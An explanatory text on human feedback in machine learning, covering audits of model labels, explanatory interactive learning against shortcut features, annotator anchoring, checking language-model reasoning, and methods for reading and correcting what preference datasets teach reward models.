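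But if half of each model's mistakes are shared, the models disagree on only 1,000 comments and 500 errors remain. The higher agreement looks reassuring, but the labels are worse. Moderators can detect this by also reading a random sample of the comments on which the models agree. In a sample of 200, they would expect about two errors in the first case and 11 in the second.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which used a language model to classify research papers, shows how such an audit works. One label recorded whether a paper was motivated by ethics or safety. A second model agreed with the first on 85% of papers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46 because most papers were labelled as having this motivation. People then reviewed 34 disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. For labels about race and social harm, on which the main findings depended, kappa was between 0.70 and 0.91. The paper's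 labels also agreed closely with another team's classification of similar papers about ethics, but not about safety, because the other team had defined safety more broadly, a difference that more accurate labelling would not have removed.

These checks work only if people make the judgements themselves. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught doing so. A developer who pays for new human data may therefore be buying more model output. The forum could watch for this by occasionally having moderators label comments together in the same room.

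## Explanations that annotators see and correct

A model can label every comment as the moderators would, but for a bad reason. Suppose one member, Rex, wrote all the insulting comments in the training data and nothing else. The model could then get every label right by checking for Rex's username instead of for insults. If the software shows moderators the model's reasons, they can object to them, and training can take their objections into account. In experiments with planted clues, this restored most or all of the lost accuracy. Studies of real annotators are less encouraging, because explanations can also persuade people to accept the model's mistakes.

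### Two models that the labels can't separate

Suppose a logistic regression has two features, each 1 or 0: whether the comment contains an insult, and whether Rex wrote it. The table shows the probability of "hide" under two sets of weights, both with a bias of −1.

| Comment | Username model (insult 1.5, Rex 1.5) | Insult model (insult 3, Rex 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Insult by Rex | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harmless comment by someone else | 0.27 | 0.27 |
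| Insult by someone else | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Harmless comment by Rex | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The training data contains only the first two kinds of comment, and both models treat those identically, so labelling more of them can't show which model is better. Gradient descent favours the username model. The two features have the same value in every training comment, so their weights get the same update at each step and stay equal if they start equal.

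Labelling either of the other kinds of comment would help to distinguish the models. Uncertainty sampling would favour such comments, because 0.62 is close to 0.5, but it can't select a comment that nobody has posted. Checking accuracy on held-out comments from the same period wouldn't help either, because Rex wrote all the insults there too.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a real case in which a model meant to set priorities for treating pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients returned less often because the hospitals had given them better care. Although the records were accurate, a hospital that relied on the model could have given these high-risk patients less care.

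### Correcting the reason as well as the label

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed explanatory interactive learning, which adds explanations to the active learning loop:

1. **Query.** The software selects a comment, for example by uncertainty sampling.
2. **Prediction.** The model labels it.
3. **Explanation.** The software highlights the parts of the comment that most influenced the label.
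4. **Correction.** A moderator checks the label and the highlighted parts, and corrects them if necessary.
5. **Update.** The software adds the answer to the training data and retrains the model.

The explanations came from LIME, a tool that works with almost any model. LIME makes many variations of a comment by removing some of its words, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, emphasizing variations close to the original. The words with the largest weights in this linear model become the explanation.

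If the label and the explanation are both right, the moderator does nothing more. If the label is wrong, the moderator corrects it, as in ordinary active learning. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the moderator marks the parts that should not have counted. Ordinary active learning has no way to record this last correction, so the username model would be marked correct every time it hid one of Rex's insults.

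*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system, EluciDebug, which sorted email and showed users how much each word counted towards "work" or "personal". Users could raise or lower a word's weight directly, and they adapted the system to their needs more quickly than with labels. This is practical for a simple model with one weight per word, but a neural network has no single weight for a username, so people have to correct it through training.

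### Turning a correction into new examples

Teso and Kersting's method turns each correction into counterexamples. These are copies of the comment with the same label but a different value for the feature the moderator marked as irrelevant. If a moderator marks two features and the software makes three copies for each, one correction adds six examples.

For Rex's insult, the software would put other members' names on the copies and keep the label "hide". The username model gives "hide" a probability of 0.62 on each copy, for a loss of 0.47. The insult model gives it 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. Both models had the same loss on the original comment, so the copies provide information for distinguishing them that the original labels lacked.

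Training on these copies raises the weight on insults, but it doesn't directly lower the weight on Rex's username, because that feature is 0 in every copy. The forum would also want copies of harmless comments with Rex's name and the label "keep". The username model's loss on one of those is 0.97, and a training step on it would reduce the username's weight.

This method works with any type of model, but somebody has to decide which replacements are sensible. Swapping usernames is easy, but replacing a word in the middle of a sentence could change the meaning, and then the copied label might be wrong.

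### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross and colleagues instead change the loss, so that the model pays a price for being sensitive to anything an annotator has marked as irrelevant:

L = −Σₙ ln p(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k ln ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, where p(yₙ) is the probability the model assigns to the annotator's label for comment n. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if the annotator marked feature d as irrelevant in that comment and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability of label k. The derivative measures how much a small change in the feature would change the log probabilities. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ.

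With only two labels, the derivative for the username is w(1 − 2p), where w is the username's weight and p is the probability of "hide". For Rex's insult, the username model has w = 1.5 and p = 0.88, so the squared derivative is 1.31. With λ₁ at 0.1, the losses for this comment, leaving out the last term, are:

| | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username model | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
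| Insult model | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

Training now favours the insult model. The standard penalty on large parameters would have favoured the other model, because 1.5² + 1.5² is half of 3².

Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by testing which value gives the highest accuracy on held-out data. That fails here because the held-out comments contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, as they are in this example. In their test, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the model to guessing. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), which sets out several methods of this kind, repeats the advice.

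When a comment's p is 0.5, 1 − 2p is zero, so the penalty vanishes however heavily the model relies on the username. This is a problem for active learning, because uncertainty sampling selects exactly these comments. A forum with two labels could apply the penalty to comments that the model classifies confidently. It could also use only the predicted label's logarithm in the penalty, which Ross and colleagues found worked about as well.

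### How much accuracy corrections recover

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the squares, their network was 96% accurate on the test images. With them, it was 99.6% accurate on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Penalising sensitivity to the squares restored the original test accuracy.

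Teso and Kersting planted similar squares in pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image, and 85% with Ross and colleagues' penalty. Several counterexamples per image worked slightly better than the penalty.

Corrections can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. On small coloured images where either of two rules gave the right answer, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. Training it to ignore everything except the corners cut that to fewer than 100. However, training it to ignore the corners slowed learning at first, because the remaining rule was harder. Ross and colleagues had to annotate about 1,000 images to make the network switch rules, but only 50 when every training batch included some of the annotated images.

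Corrections also work only if the model can learn from them. Teso and Kersting tested two versions of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on the same coloured images. The version that favours rules with few features moved clearly towards the rule that the corrections supported, while the other hardly changed.

In all these tests, software simulated the annotator and marked every misleading feature correctly. Schramowski and colleagues, in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), applied the method to a real scientific task, judging from images how well crops resist disease. The networks had been relying partly on the background. Feedback on their explanations redirected them to the plant, so the researchers did not have to discard the models.

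When nobody knows which features are misleading, Ross and colleagues train one model, mark whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, train another under that restriction, and repeat. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that rely on different features. On the digits, the second model ignored the grey squares, but some later ones started using them again. A moderator who had never suspected that a model relied on the username might notice this when comparing two such models.

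### When explanations lead annotators astray

Ghai and colleagues tested people's reactions in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020). They asked 36 online workers to judge from census data whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the data, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with a chart of the five features that influenced it most. Everyone labelled 40 cases chosen by uncertainty sampling, 20 for a model that had just started learning and 20 for one that had already learned from 200 labels.

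| | Data only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with new model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Agreed with experienced model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct labels for new model | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct labels for experienced model | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |

Compared with seeing only the prediction, explanations improved the labels of people who had done well in a practice session and worsened the labels of those who had done badly. The averages don't show this difference. The weaker group also accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. This is anchoring, in which a suggested answer pulls a person's judgement towards it. Ghai and colleagues had expected the opposite, that explanations would most help the people who knew least.

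Explanations made people's trust more accurate. Those who saw them rated their trust in the new model at 2.42 out of 5 on average and in the experienced one at 2.99, while people who saw only the data rated the two about equally. Explanations increased reported workload only for people with some knowledge of AI, perhaps because they examined the charts more carefully. Explanations reduced satisfaction only for people who said they didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

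None of this measurably changed how much the models learned from the labels. But with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the difference between stronger and weaker annotators needs to be tested with more people. The forum could reduce the risk of anchoring by asking new moderators for their own label before showing them the model's reasons.

People rated explanations higher when the model's prediction was correct. They also seemed to do this when they had rejected the prediction, though the evidence for this was weaker. So if a moderator overrules the model but finds its explanation sensible, the forum could ask a second moderator.

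People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to its value. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. People given actionable explanations made an average error of 2.52 per selection in the test, compared with 3.05 for those given placebic explanations and 2.87 for those given none. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly.

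### Does the order of mistakes matter?

A moderator who sees several good explanations first may stop checking carefully, while one who sees several bad ones first may stop trusting the model. Nourani and colleagues found such order effects in 2021, but the people in their study couldn't correct the model. A 2020 study that allowed corrections found no effect of order on trust.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments. People saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where the model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

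In one experiment, 359 people checked a model's boxes on 40 images in a single session. The model's boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but the share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third. In all three groups, people's own boxes covered about 76% of the true area on average. The order of mistakes had a clear effect only on hard images where the model's box was wrong. On those images, the final box overlapped the model's by 19% among people who had seen many early mistakes, compared with 24% in the other groups. Early mistakes made people slightly more independent of the model, but they reported almost the same trust in it as the other groups did.

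In the other experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had learned from their feedback between them. The second session was the same for everyone. Whether the first session had been better than the second, worse or the same had no effect on agreement or trust, and only a tiny effect on the accuracy of corrections.

Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning. That is reasonable for a simple visual task with a visible right answer. But order could more easily influence moderators who judge sarcasm for several hours, so the forum might still mix easy and hard comments, which takes almost no effort.

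### Does giving feedback reduce trust?

Correcting a model draws attention to its mistakes. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied whether this changes people's opinion of the model. They ran three experiments with simulated models that stayed 80% accurate whatever feedback people gave.

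| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of more detailed feedback | Perceived accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | Correct boxes around faces | People thought the model had changed for the worse | Fell |
| 2 | 144 | Correct the words behind a text's label | None found | Rose |
| 3 | 94 | As in 2, with the order varied | None found | Rose |

According to the published summary, feedback on the faces lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In the detailed results of Experiment 1, however, the difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference in trust was not significant. Half of the conditions also reused data from the 2020 study, so the experiment does not independently confirm that study. Telling people that the model was learning from their feedback made no difference.

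Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the contrast. A box around a face is either right or wrong, so correcting it feels like repairing someone else's mistake. Choosing the words that best explain a label is partly a matter of opinion, so people may feel that they are teaching the model to think as they do. But the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, one used images and the others used text. A better test would give everyone the same texts and ask some people for factual corrections and others for opinions.

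The people in the text experiments thought a model was improving when it wasn't. Moderators who correct highlighted words do much the same job, so the forum shouldn't rely on moderators' impressions to decide when to stop training.

### Checking a language model's reasoning

Explanations can also help people check a single answer without training a model. For example, a language model might generate an explanation for moderators that a comment breaks rule 4 because the rule covers personal attacks and the comment calls another member a liar. A moderator then has to find any faulty step in that reasoning.

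*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with school mathematics problems. 125 undergraduates each received ten worked solutions, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. All three formats summarised the problem, gave each variable its own colour and let students move through the steps at their own pace. One presented the reasoning as text, another as simple code and the third as a diagram.

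| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format was significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, but no two formats differed significantly in time. The study also did not show that the diagram helped students judge solutions better than the other interactive formats did.

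Nine of the ten solutions contained a mistake, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because a student can't do that just by calling every solution wrong. A forum's model would probably be right most of the time, and moderators who expect correct answers might check less carefully. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study also provides little evidence about how often each format leads people to reject good reasoning.

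### Reading explanations as a way to choose data

Developers often read a model's explanations, notice something odd and collect more examples of it. For instance, if a classifier calls a sarcastic restaurant review positive because it contains the word "like", a developer might look for more sarcastic reviews. Nguyen and Ghose (2023), in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?*, argue that this is active learning, with a person's judgement in place of the acquisition function. Both the person and the function use the current model and a pool of unlabelled data to choose what annotators should label next.

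If they are right, researchers should judge explanations used for this purpose by the same test as any acquisition function, namely how accurate the model becomes for a given number of labels. Running that test with people is expensive, so Nguyen and Ghose replaced the person with a formula. It looks for pairs of texts that the model labels differently for similar reasons. Let qᵢ be the list of weights that explains the prediction for text i, and xᵢ the text's features. The score of text i is

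Cᵢ = Σⱼ A_ij B_ij

where A_ij = (qᵢ ⊙ xᵢ) · (qⱼ ⊙ xⱼ) measures how similar the two explanations are, and B_ij is 1 if the model gives the texts different labels and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists item by item.

Suppose the model hides comment 1 but keeps comments 2 and 3. The similarity is 0.7 between comments 1 and 2, 0.8 between 1 and 3, and 0.3 between 2 and 3. Comment 1 scores 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, comment 2 scores 0.7 and comment 3 scores 0.8. The similarity between comments 2 and 3 doesn't count, because they have the same label. The software then searches the pool for comments that resemble the high-scoring ones and sends those to annotators.

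Nguyen and Ghose started with 100 labelled texts from a dataset that sorts sentiment into five classes, then added batches of 200 from a pool of 2,900. Averaged over four runs, their method beat random selection and two standard strategies, entropy sampling and margin sampling, neither of which was significantly better than random. The result is promising, but it comes from one dataset and one type of model, and no person took part in the experiment.

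The formula also misses shortcuts that a person would notice. The username model hides all of Rex's comments, so no two of them have different labels, and the formula would never flag one because of another. A moderator who read a few explanations would spot the username immediately. But people can get tired or anchored, which doesn't affect the formula. A fuller test would plant a shortcut like the username, give people and the standard strategies the same number of labels, and count the time people spend reading explanations as part of the effort.

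### When the explanation itself is wrong

All of these methods depend on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually relies on. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) makes this a condition of the penalty method: constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. Mistakes by the software and by the moderator have different results:

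| Mistake | What training then does |
|---|---|
| The model relies on the username, but the explanation omits it | The moderator approves, and the shortcut stays |
| The explanation highlights the username, but the model ignores it | The correction changes little, and the moderator trusts the model less than it deserves |
| The explanation is faithful, but the moderator marks a useful word as irrelevant | The model loses good evidence |

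Omission is probably the most dangerous, because it reassures people. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of the same training session, with identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the model had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and 12% when they did not. An unfaithful explanation that highlighted the right features could therefore lead people to trust a model that had learned the wrong rule.

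Explanations can omit features that a model relies on. Ross and colleagues combined measurements of flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could identify the class. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the model had been relying on them. Yet the only important feature LIME listed came from the tumour data. LIME's explanations also differ from run to run, because it tests only a random sample of variations on the input. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each explanation and kept the features that appeared most often.

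Derivatives avoid this randomness and accurately describe how the model responds to small changes. But a username can't change slightly, because either Rex wrote the comment or somebody else did. A neural network's output could be almost flat near both values of the feature and steep in between. The penalty would then be close to zero even though swapping the username reversed the decision.

The third kind of mistake needs a different remedy, since better explanations wouldn't prevent it. Ross and colleagues penalized marked features instead of deleting them, partly because annotators can be imprecise. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to counterexamples from people who aren't experts. The same problem arises when people correct something other than individual features. In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025) let 14 people drag points around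 a map of how a network grouped its examples, and added their rearrangement to the loss. This improved accuracy, but the team warns that the method can build a user's biases into the model.

Even a faithful explanation and a correct objection may not fix the model, because it can switch to another clue. If Rex always signs off with "cheers", a penalty on the username could make the model rely on that word instead. The forum can check for both problems without an explanation tool. It can swap usernames and sign-offs between comments and count how many decisions change. It can also have moderators label any harmless comments that Rex eventually posts.

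## Reading and editing what preference data teaches

When a model hides a comment because Rex wrote it, a moderator who sees the explanation can object to that prediction. Preference data needs a different kind of explanation. A forum with 10,000 comparisons usually has no record of the reasons behind them, and nobody has time to read every comparison and work out what a reward model will learn. Several recent methods summarise such data in words, and some let people correct what the model has inferred. These methods have exposed serious faults in widely used datasets. But the summaries leave a lot out, and people sometimes prefer a summary that predicts their choices no better than the alternative.

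### One choice, several possible reasons

Suppose a moderator prefers reply A to reply B. Reply A names the broken rule, apologises for hiding the comment and runs to 80 words. Reply B does none of these things. The choice doesn't show whether the rule, the apology or the length decided it.

A Bradley–Terry reward model attributes a preference to every difference between the two replies, much as the logistic regression in the first section raised its weight on polite words after a single "hide" label. If two long replies both named the rule and only one apologised, comparing them would give information only about apologies, but real replies rarely differ in just one way.

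The problem grows with the number of features. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) represented each option by 4,096 numbers and asked each person to make 20 choices. That leaves at least 4,076 independent ways to change the weights without changing the prediction for any of the 20 choices. People usually rule out most of the possible explanations for a choice by common sense, which a standard reward model lacks. For example, few people would conclude that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State likes names that come early in the alphabet.

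### From differences to named features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that looks for the differences that matter without anyone listing them in advance. It has four steps:

1. **Differences.** An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The software subtracts one response's list from the other's.
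2. **Features.** A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, rewrites each list of differences as 32 features, of which only about four are active for any pair. Training makes the features reconstruct the original list as accurately as possible. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that response B does.
3. **Names.** A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another language model then applies that description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the name only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values.
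4. **Choices.** For each named feature, a logistic regression estimates how strongly it predicts people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers that the regression estimates.

The word count matters because people often prefer longer responses. Suppose moderators compare 400 pairs in which one reply apologises. The apologetic reply is longer in 300 pairs, of which it wins 210, and shorter in 100, of which it wins 30. It wins 60% overall, but length accounts for the whole effect, because the longer reply wins 70% of the time in both groups.

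The first three steps show which preferences a dataset could reveal, without using people's choices. If every draft reply apologises, no number of comparisons will show whether moderators like apologies. Movva and colleagues found a clear contrast between two datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Those in Community Alignment came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. The forum could run these steps on its draft replies before asking moderators to compare any.

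### How much four features can predict

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. They measured its predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gave response A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen comparison that A won than in a randomly chosen one that A lost. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

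The features had an average AUC of 0.672 across five of the datasets, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model with three billion parameters. On average, they achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, with only about four active features per pair. This share ranged from 93% on LMArena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers, to 30% on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

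The team also compared the features with Community Alignment annotators' written explanations, which the method had not used. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one feature active for the same pair. Four randomly chosen inactive features matched 33.3%, so some of the matches were probably coincidences.

### What the annotators rewarded

The table shows how some features changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

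| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
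| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The datasets differ on refusals. LMArena users strongly preferred responses that did what they asked, and the strongest examples were pairs in which one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other complied, whereas HH-RLHF annotators preferred refusals. Developers often combine several datasets to train a model, and these two would give it conflicting training on refusals. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that ordinary comparisons discourage clarifying questions, and the preference for immediate advice in HH-RLHF is consistent with this.

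Annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request. One person had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and received advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who ask about it.

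### Correlation and cause

These features predict choices but may not have caused them. The regression controls for length but not for the other features, so a preference for headings could partly be a preference for well-organised answers, which tend to have headings. This matters a great deal for deciding what people want, but less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because training can pick up a correlation whether or not it reflects anyone's reason for choosing.

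The forum could test a reason directly by writing pairs of replies that differ in only one respect. Suppose apologies appear to add 15 points to a reply's win rate in the regression. If moderators then judge 200 pairs that differ only by an apology and choose the apologetic version about half the time, the 15 points must have come from something else that tends to accompany apologies.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) ran a different kind of causal test to study which features a language model uses during preference training. They left the model unchanged and trained a small add-on to turn the model's sparse-autoencoder features up or down. They then switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the training loss, where lower is better.

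| Model size (parameters) | All changes on | Style features off | Honesty, safety and ethics features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2.58 | 5.12 | 2.63 |
| 9 billion | 2.46 | 3.21 | 2.67 |

Style features, such as list formatting and punctuation, accounted for most of the add-on's effect. This is good evidence that the add-on fitted the preference data largely through presentation. It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference training, because the add-on also cut the larger model's score on a mathematics test from 76% to zero, while the model scored 78% after ordinary training.

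### Relabelling the harmful choices

Once a feature has a name, developers can find the comparisons that show it. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena comparisons with the largest values of the refusal feature and swapped the winner and loser in each. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the corrected data, then tested both on RewardBench 2, a collection of prompts that each have one good response and several bad ones.

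On the safety questions, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original data had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe responses. Its scores on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The corrected model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions. The team did not train a chatbot with it, so the effect on users is unknown.

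Relabelling also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which would raise its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%.

The correction overrides the real preferences of LMArena users because the researchers considered the responses they chose harmful. That is easy to defend for instructions that help someone commit a crime, but it would be harder if a forum swapped every choice in which moderators preferred a blunt reply. The method does at least make the decision visible, since anyone can read the feature's name and the affected comparisons.

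Developers can also let some features vary from person to person. In Community Alignment, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of a person's conversations to adjust this one preference, which raised the AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but the forum could use the same approach to adapt a reply's layout to each member while keeping its account of the rules the same for everyone.

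### Letting people correct the inference

Wojtowicz and colleagues start with reasons expressed in words, whereas Movva and colleagues find features in the data and then name them. A language model reads pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one. It condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for movies or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. It then compares options on each dimension, and the software uses these comparisons to find the direction in the 4,096 numbers that corresponds to that dimension. A person's preferences become one weight per dimension instead of 4,096 weights.

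After each choice, the software can show the person what it has inferred about the three dimensions on which the options differ most. In one version, the person affirms or removes each inference. In the other, the person can move it to another of five levels, which for movies run from "skip" to "love". The software then finds the weights θ that minimise

−Σ ln P(choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

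The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the person's choices. The second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards θ̄, the average of the inferences after the person's edits, with strength μ.

Suppose the software infers from three choices that a moderator values courtesy, with strengths of 2, 1 and 1. If the moderator removes the last inference, it counts as zero and the average falls to (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1. The moderator can also reverse the inference, which removal can't do, by changing it to a dislike with a strength of −1. The average is then (2 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.67.

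Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two movies they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers repeatedly fitted the model to 19 of them and predicted the one left out. In each experiment, about a third of participants only made choices, a third could also affirm or remove inferences, and a third could also choose levels.

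| Comparison | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, movies |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Affirming or removing inferences, against named dimensions alone | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Choosing levels, against named dimensions alone | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

An improvement of 8.1 points means about 8 more correct predictions in every 100. The random baseline was weak because its dimensions, though equal in number, pointed in directions with no particular meaning. The researchers also tried principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the options vary most, regardless of meaning. The named dimensions predicted better than these on moral dilemmas but only about as well on movies. For movies, then, naming the dimensions made the model readable without changing its accuracy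 much.

Edits helped most when the software had seen only a few choices. By the 20th choice, models with and without edits were converging. A forum would therefore benefit most from asking new moderators to check the software's inferences.

Replies to forum members may be a harder case than movies. Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for language models' responses, including conciseness, structure and clarity. These captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14–17% in the other three domains. The researchers did not test these 15 dimensions with people.

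### Three other ways to explain feedback

Other methods explain different parts of the process from comparison to reply:

| Approach | What it explains | What developers can change | How researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering written principles | Which rules would reproduce people's choices | The rules that an AI judge applies | Share of choices the judge reproduces |
| Building reward models from readable parts | Which features raise or lower a score, or which part of the model produces it | The weight on a feature or part | Accuracy on benchmarks, and changes in scores after an edit |
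| Tracing a bad response | Which comparisons probably led to it | The reward model, then the language model | Win rates against the model before the change |

### Recovering the unwritten rules

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces comparisons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with comparisons and look for the short list of principles that best reproduces them. If p is the set of people's choices and p(c) is the set of choices that a language model makes when it follows constitution c, the aim is to

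maximise agreement(p, p(c)), with at most n principles in c

A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons. A principle that is right on 40 comparisons, wrong on 15 and irrelevant to 45 has a net score of 25. The software keeps the principles with the highest net scores and drops those that apply to less than 10% of the data.

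When people's preferences resemble the language model's own, it is hard to tell whether such a list of principles works. On a set of general comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the choices, so that the model had to follow principles that contradicted its usual choices. With principles learned from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of new reversed comparisons, compared with 27% without them, so the principles must have carried information about the data.

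The researchers acknowledge that several lists of principles might fit equally well, and that people may not have used any of the principles. For example, a principle favouring overly long responses matched 57% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), though probably nobody there set out to reward excessive length.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking ten features or principles from each on five datasets. When they controlled for length, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also did not capture the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena. But on a dataset about safety, the principles did at least as well as the features. The features tended to be specific and the principles general, so a forum might use features to look for faults and principles to draft a policy that moderators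 can edit.

### Reward models with readable parts

Instead of explaining the data, developers can build a reward model whose score people can take apart. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model, halfway through its layers. The score is then a weighted sum of the features:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ its weight. Suppose a forum reply has a strength of 2 for naming the rule, with a weight of 0.5, and a strength of 3 for apologising, with a weight of 0.2. Its score is 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. If the forum finds that its model apologises too much, it can set the weight on apologies to zero. This reply's score falls to 1.0, and replies without apologies keep the same score.

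Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of edit by multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature. This raised the scores of good responses to safety questions and hardly changed those of other responses. They did not train a language model on the edited scores. Their results also show that readable features don't have to make a reward model less accurate. Their largest reward model, with about four billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and the best similar open model at 71.8.

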